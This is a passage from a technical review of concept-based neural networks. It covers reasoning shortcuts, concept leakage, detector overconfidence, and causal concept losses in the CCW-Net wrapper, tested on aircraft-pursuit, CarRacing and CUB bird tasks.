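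Training on several tasks that use the same concepts worked best in the digit experiments. With only three sums, a detector can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. But it then gets the product of 0 and 2 wrong, because it reads both digits as 1 and 1 × 1 is not 0. Learning both operations together raised the digit scores to at least 98.

A second task helps much less when the rules are implications, because detectors that never fire or always fire can satisfy any number of such rules at once, as long as the rules refer only to the presence of concepts.

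An implication benefits more from reconstruction, which requires a second network to recover the input from the concepts and some separate information about style. If this works perfectly, the detectors must respond differently to each of the four states. The three "stop" states then take the three responses in which at least one detector is on, so the empty road must get "both off". Reconstruction therefore supplies the direction that an implication lacks, so all three rules then allow the same six assignments. One of these still swaps pedestrians and red lights.

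The biased sums have the same weakness, because swapping even and odd digits still keeps all ten digits distinct. Reconstruction alone left the digit scores at about zero and lowered the class scores of two methods. Reconstruction is also hard to achieve for complex images, so the figure of six in the table is a best case.

Separate processing means each detector can depend only on its own concept. For the equivalence, this leaves only the correct assignment. For the implications, every wrong assignment that remains has a detector that is never on or always on, so an implication still needs concept labels or reconstruction. Digits in separate images are easy to process separately, but a street photograph first needs a step that finds the pedestrian and the traffic light. If that step uses labels for them, the concepts already have some supervision.

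### Detectors that admit they don't know

When the data don't determine what a detector means, its output should at least be uncertain. On an image labelled "stop", the equivalence allows three combinations of concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving each combination an equal probability, here one third.

Most networks can't represent this, because they treat the concepts as independent given the image. If the detectors output p and q, the probability of neither concept is (1 − p)(1 − q). The loss is zero only if this probability is zero, so at least one detector has to output exactly 1. Giving each of the three combinations a probability of 1/3 would require p = q = 2/3, but independent detectors would then give "neither" a probability of 1/9, for a loss of about 0.12. Training removes this loss by making one detector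 certain, with no evidence about which one. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that such losses cause this overconfidence in general.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) models the concepts jointly, while BEARS trains several sets of detectors to differ from one another and averages their outputs. Neither method recovers the right meaning without further information, but the uncertainty can show which concepts need labels. This uncertainty is less informative for a concept-to-class implication, where all four combinations of concept values fit every "stop" image. The ideal detectors would output 0.5 on all of these images, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but does not explain anything.

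### Learning the rule as well

In the class-driven method of 2020 and in Logic Explained Networks, the network also learns the rule, which allows more shortcuts because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) therefore ask when training is guaranteed to recover both the intended concepts and the intended rule. They still count the concepts as recovered if the detectors are reordered or their values are inverted, as long as the learned rule undoes the change.

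Their main theorem concerns deterministic solutions, which always respond the same way to the same true combination of concepts. If every deterministic pair of detectors and rule that fits the training data has the intended meaning, so does every network that fits the data perfectly. The theorem assumes that a network can't become more confident in a class by hedging between concept combinations that belong to different classes. It also assumes that the image determines the concepts, which would fail if a branch hid a bird's beak, and that the concepts determine the class.

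Few realistic tasks seem likely to meet the condition. Bortolotti and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. Even a detector that reads each digit separately can output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit without changing the answer. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, scored 99% on the class and 43% on the digits. Methods that learned the rule scored 90% to 99% on the class and 7% to 49% on the digits. Adding reconstruction, entropy and contrastive losses did not improve the digit scores, even in combination.

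Another experiment left out all pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The table shows how well the networks predicted the class for the kinds of pairs seen in training and for the missing kind.

| Extra labels | Familiar pairs | Missing kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% |
| Concepts | 97% | 40% |
| Rule (the class for given digits) | 99% | 1% |
| Concepts and rule | 97% | 97% |

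Without extra labels, a network could subtract the second digit's parity from the first digit's, which works for every pair in the training data and fails for every pair missing from it. Even with complete concept labels, the network learned a bad rule. This matters for any explanation function learned from a sample that lacks some combinations of concepts.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide test tasks and formal procedures for checking a task for shortcuts before training, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Exact checks may be infeasible for large tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time. It also shows that checking whether two concept values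 can be swapped is not enough, since three or more may be interchangeable in a cycle.

### Accurate detectors that carry extra class information

A detector can also recognise its concept correctly but carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a person is male, and whose output for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a detector's output sharing more information with the class than the true concept does.

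The constraint losses of 2020 encourage leakage because they compare raw outputs rather than active regions. Suppose the explanation function for "bird" can use only the wing detector, which outputs 0.95 on birds and 0.6 on aeroplanes. At a cut-off of 0.5, it correctly detects wings on both. But a neuron that computes the sigmoid of 20 × wing − 15.5 returns 0.97 for the birds and 0.03 for the aeroplanes. The equivalence loss is then close to zero, although the printed rule "Bird ↔ Wing" is false for every aeroplane. The weaker rule "Bird → Wing" doesn't encourage this separation, because an aeroplane with wings satisfies it.

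Checking detectors against concept labels may not reveal this leakage, because the wing detector makes no errors at the cut-off. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far a network's class accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. The logic-gate model for bird species reached 81% with its own detectors and 64% with the annotated concepts, so its leakage would be 17 points if 64% were the best possible. However, a network can leak without exceeding that limit if it makes other mistakes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* therefore adds concepts in order, from least to most related to the class, and checks at each step whether the learned outputs predict the class better than the true concepts do.

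*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports two proposed causes: too few concepts to describe the class, and internal representations that mix several concepts. Some researchers address the first by adding unnamed outputs that can hold the remaining information. This may reduce the extra information carried by the named detectors, but the class can then depend on outputs that the rules about beaks and wings don't cover. In the wing example, rounding the detectors' outputs to 0 or 1 before passing them to the explanation function would block the extra information, but it would not help if a detector switched on for the wrong things.

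## From coinciding regions to dependence: losses that change a concept and watch the output

A detector may fire on the right images without influencing the class. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a bird classifier whose "red plumage" detector fires on every cardinal, although the prediction depends on the crest. If the detector fires on no other bird, "cardinal ↔ red plumage" holds on every image and its constraint loss can be zero, but switching the detector off would leave the prediction unchanged.

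Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured a case like this. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Then they recoloured each test bar without changing anything else. The predictions stayed the same, so the effect of colour (the average output with the concept switched on minus the average with it off) was zero. TCAV, a correlational method, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Recolouring a drawn bar is easy, but removing the crest from a photographed cardinal takes a good generative model.

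### An earlier test of finished networks

*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) tests whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class in a trained network. The method trains a concept detector on the activations of a chosen hidden layer. The detector is a copy of the network's remaining layers, because the network can't use a concept that those layers can't extract. The method then compares the class output T with the detector's output C on unlabelled images.

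For "T → C", a counterexample at threshold t is an image with T above t and C below 1 − t. Let F be the number of counterexamples, TP the number of images with T above t and C above 1 − t, and TN the number with T below t and C below 1 − t. The score at t is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), with P = TP / (TP + F) and R = TN / (TN + F).

The final measure is the area under the curve of this score as t goes from 0 to 1. It is 1 if there are no counterexamples at any threshold, and 0.5 if the two outputs are independent and evenly spread. Swapping T and C gives the measure for sufficiency.

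One experiment used photographs of dogs and cats with the word "dog" or "cat" written on them. When the captions always matched the animals, the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". When the captions were random words, there was no tangible relation between caption and class.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili call these relations causal, but the measure only compares active regions. If every dog in the sample has the right caption, a network that recognises dogs by their ears could score just as high. Another of their experiments is more convincing because the sample included dogs captioned "cat" and cats captioned "dog", so the caption did not always match the animal. The caption "cat" counted against the class "dog" with a score of 0.96, so the network was evidently using the captions.

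### Training on swapped internal states

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned such changes into a training loss in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "A and B" correctly on all four inputs, with one hidden unit meant to represent A and another B. Suppose both inputs are true, but the A unit is set to the value it has when A is true and B is false. A is true in both cases, so the answer should still be "true". The network answers "false" because its A unit also depends slightly on B. It gets 26 of the 32 possible swaps right. One training step on a swap corrected the rest.

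They also tested the method on grids of four handwritten digits, in which the first digit determines which of the others is the answer. In the test grids, digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared during training. Ordinary training scored 0% on these grids, as did training the network to also predict each digit from the matching part of the network. Training on swaps scored 93.9%, but simply pasting digits from one grid into another during training scored 90.9%, so much of the gain may come from seeing new combinations.

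This method needs a hand-written program that supplies the right answer after every swap. Rountree and colleagues need only concept labels.

### One vector per concept

The Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) replaces the last stage of a trained network and leaves the earlier layers frozen. An encoder turns the frozen layers' internal representation into one vector for each concept, and a new output stage, the head, computes the output from these vectors alone. Each vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the output of that concept's detector. Its direction can represent how the concept appears, such as how steep a climb is.

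The head is an attention layer, which linearly transforms the concept vectors and adds them up using weights that sum to 1. A vector of length zero adds nothing to this sum but still takes up some of the weight. Suppose there are three concepts and only "crest" is active, with a raw attention score of 2, while the other two score 0. The crest's weight is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79. If "red plumage" also becomes active with a score of 2, the crest's weight falls to 0.47. Activating one concept therefore reduces the weights of the others, unless training discourages it.

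To test what would happen if an absent concept were present, the method needs a plausible vector for it, with a direction as well as a length. A separate generative model, a normalising flow, learns how each concept's vectors vary with the concept labels and the input. To switch a concept on or off, the method flips its label and draws a vector from the flow. In the control tasks, the wrapper first trains for ten epochs on the task and the concept labels. The flow then trains on the resulting vectors, and after that the losses below apply.

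### Four losses

Let h be the head, M the list of concept vectors, Ŷ = h(M) the network's output and Y the expert's output that it should imitate. Rountree and colleagues compare outputs before and after three changes:

- D = Ŷ − h(0) is the effect of switching on all the concept vectors, starting from zero.
- Dⱼ is the effect of switching on only concept j's vector, starting from zero.
- Sⱼ is the effect of replacing concept j's vector with a counterfactual one while the others stay as they are.

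Outputs can have several components, so ‖ ‖ stands for the size of a change. The number of concepts present is n.

| Name | Loss on one example | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Σ ‖Sⱼ‖² over absent concepts | Switching on an absent concept changes nothing |
| Sufficiency | ‖h(0) + Σ Dⱼ − Y‖², sum over present concepts | The separate effects of the present concepts add up to the right output |
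| Independence | ‖D − Σ Dⱼ‖², sum over all concepts | The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects |
| Presence | Σ max{0, ‖D‖/n − ‖Dⱼ‖}² over present concepts | Each present concept has at least an equal share of the effect |

In the two control tasks, each of these losses has a weight of 0.1, while the task and concept losses each have a weight of 1. The labels determine which concepts count as present, so switching a detector off can't avoid a penalty, whereas it can with an ordinary implication loss.

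The cardinal example shows why the presence loss is needed. Suppose the correct output is 1 and h(0) is 0. The crest alone gives 1, the red plumage alone gives 0, and both together give 1. Sufficiency and independence are then fully satisfied, and necessity applies only to absent concepts. The presence loss, however, is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, because the plumage alone produces less than half of the effect. It therefore penalizes the trivial solution in which one active concept produces the whole effect and the others produce none.

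But this also forces the network to use the plumage whether or not it helps. A concept that is present on every bird, such as "has eyes", would have to contribute as much as the others. The loss also accepts strange solutions. If the crest contributes 1.5 and the plumage −0.5, all the conditions on present concepts hold, although the plumage counts against "cardinal".

A head that ignores its vectors and always returns the same output has zero necessity, independence and presence loss. Only the sufficiency and task losses exclude it.

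### A different meaning of "necessary"

Logical necessity only rules out predicting a cardinal when no crest is detected. The necessity loss of CCW-Net instead requires the output to stay the same when a crest is added to a bird that lacks one, and these two requirements can conflict.

Suppose a network predicts "cardinal" exactly when it detects both red plumage and a crest, so "cardinal → crest" holds on every image. A scarlet tanager is red but has no crest. Replacing its crest vector with an active one changes the output from 0 to 1. The necessity loss penalises the network for this dependence, even though the logical rule describes it correctly. If the network ignores crests, it satisfies the loss perfectly, whether or not a crest is logically necessary.

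The independence loss doesn't fit logical formulas well either. For "red plumage and crest", each concept alone gives 0 and both together give 1, so the loss is 1. For "red plumage or crest", each concept alone gives 1, as do both together, so the loss is again 1. A cut-off can turn a sum into an "and", since two contributions of 0.4 exceed 0.5 only together, but a crest would still raise the tanager's output by 0.4.

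The losses also conflict with one another. The presence loss requires the crest vector to have an effect on birds with crests, while the necessity loss requires a crest vector to have no effect on birds without them. If effects add up, both requirements can be met only if the counterfactual vectors differ from real ones. The necessity loss makes more sense for concepts that exclude each other, such as "climb" and "dive", because a stray climb signal during a dive is an error that should not affect the head's output. Rountree and colleagues trained with these losses on two tasks, and both have concepts of this kind.

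### Aircraft, a racing game and birds

In the first task, a simulated aircraft follows another by controlling pitch and roll. The four concepts are lead pursuit (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (it points behind), climb and dive. Exactly one concept from each pair is active. The second task is CarRacing, a driving game in which one of the concepts "straight", "left" and "right" is active at a time. The third task is to recognise the 200 bird species of CUB from 112 attributes, about seven of which are active in an average image.

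For the control tasks, a separate procedure estimates how much of a change in output passes through each concept vector. It matches similar test inputs that differ in one respect, such as climbing versus diving, swaps their concept vectors step by step, and averages the results over all swap orders. For the birds, it sets each concept to "absent" in turn. The active share is the share of the total effect that comes from concepts labelled as present. The last column gives what the active share would be if every concept had the same effect.

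| Task | Model | Task error | Active share (%) | Even spread (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 0.125 | 94.5 ± 2.2 | 50 |
| | CCW-Net without the four losses | 0.124 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 50 |
| | CW-Net | 0.122 | 50.0 ± 6.2 | 50 |
| CarRacing | CCW-Net | 0.0419 | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 33 |
| | CCW-Net without the four losses | 0.0419 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 33 |
| | CW-Net | 0.0015 | 33.1 ± 1.6 | 33 |
| CUB | CCW-Net without the four losses | not reported | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 6 |
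| | Concept bottleneck model | not reported | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 6 |

CW-Net is an earlier wrapper with a different architecture and a single number for each concept. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The four losses add 6.4 points on the aircraft task. They add 2.3 points on CarRacing, which is within the variation between runs. The bird models did not use these losses, so their results provide no evidence about the losses.

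The bird comparison has other weaknesses. Rountree and colleagues describe the two models' concept accuracies, 99.6% and 97.7%, as comparable, but with 112 attributes the models make about 0.4 and 2.6 errors per image. A model that always answered "absent" would score about 94%. Wrongly detected attributes may explain part of the bottleneck model's low active share. The frozen network had also trained on about 80% of the test images.

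A more basic problem is that the active share adds up all the active concepts. A classifier that recognised cardinals only by their crests would score 100%, even if its active "red plumage" detector had no effect. The separate shares on the aircraft task vary too much between runs to show whether each active concept matters. During lead pursuit with a climb, "lead" accounted for 62.8 ± 16.1% of the effect and "climb" for 32.0 ± 16.1%. Adding up the concepts may also explain why removing the presence loss did no harm in the ablations, where the active share went from 97.3% to 98.0%.

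### What the losses cost and where they help

On CarRacing, CCW-Net's error is 28 times that of CW-Net, although Rountree and colleagues report that both could complete the task. The error is the same without the four losses, so they are not the cause. In the CarRacing and bird versions, each concept's vector has one component, so the concept is again a single number. With 16 components and a wider encoder, the CarRacing error fell to 0.0025, but the active share fell to 75.3%.

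The aircraft version already had 16 components, and reducing them to one raised its error from 0.123 to 0.412. Much of the information the head uses is therefore in the direction of the vectors, which names like "lead pursuit" or "climb" don't describe. The output may depend on the vector named "climb" without depending much on whether the aircraft is climbing.

The four losses compete much more with the task loss in CW-Net's architecture. Adding them there raised the aircraft error from 0.122 to 0.233 and the CarRacing error from 0.0015 to 0.0276, while the active share rose by only 1.7 and 4.1 points, respectively.

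The best evidence for the losses comes from adding a placebo, a fifth aircraft concept that should have no effect. Without the four losses, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect, while the accuracy of the real concepts stayed as high as before. The head apparently relied almost entirely on a meaningless concept. With the losses, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%, which is a large improvement but still high for such a concept. The task error rose only from 0.121 to 0.124.

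Wrong labels reduce the active share more than missing ones do. With concept labels on 10% of the aircraft data, the active share was 93.3%, compared with 97.3% when all the data had labels. With errors in 10% of the labels, it fell to 71.6%, although the detectors remained almost as accurate. This is plausible because the labels determine which concepts should have an effect under these losses.

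### Effects inside the wrapper

All these effects run from a concept vector to the wrapper's output. Rountree and colleagues can measure them without worrying about hidden common causes, because the head receives only the concept vectors. But the effects don't establish claims about the world, such as that climbing causes a pilot to move the controls in a certain way, or that painting a cardinal blue would change the prediction. A vector named "red plumage" could also respond to something else. The effects also don't explain the original network's decisions, since the wrapper has replaced its last stage.

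Concept bottleneck models with added unnamed outputs do have a route around the concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, train such models to benefit when a person corrects wrong concepts one at a time. A correction can make the prediction worse if the head has learned to rely on the detectors' errors. During training, their loss corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and charges for any increase in the task loss:

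max{0, task loss after the correction − task loss before it}.

The tests used CUB with sets of 50 concepts. When training covered only the case in which all concepts were correct, 91.2% of the sampled correction orders at some point made predictions worse than they were with no corrections. Adding the new loss reduced this to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

This loss has a trivial solution as well. If the head uses only the unnamed outputs, correcting a named concept cannot make the prediction worse. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the head depending less on the named concepts, which would make them a worse explanation of its predictions.
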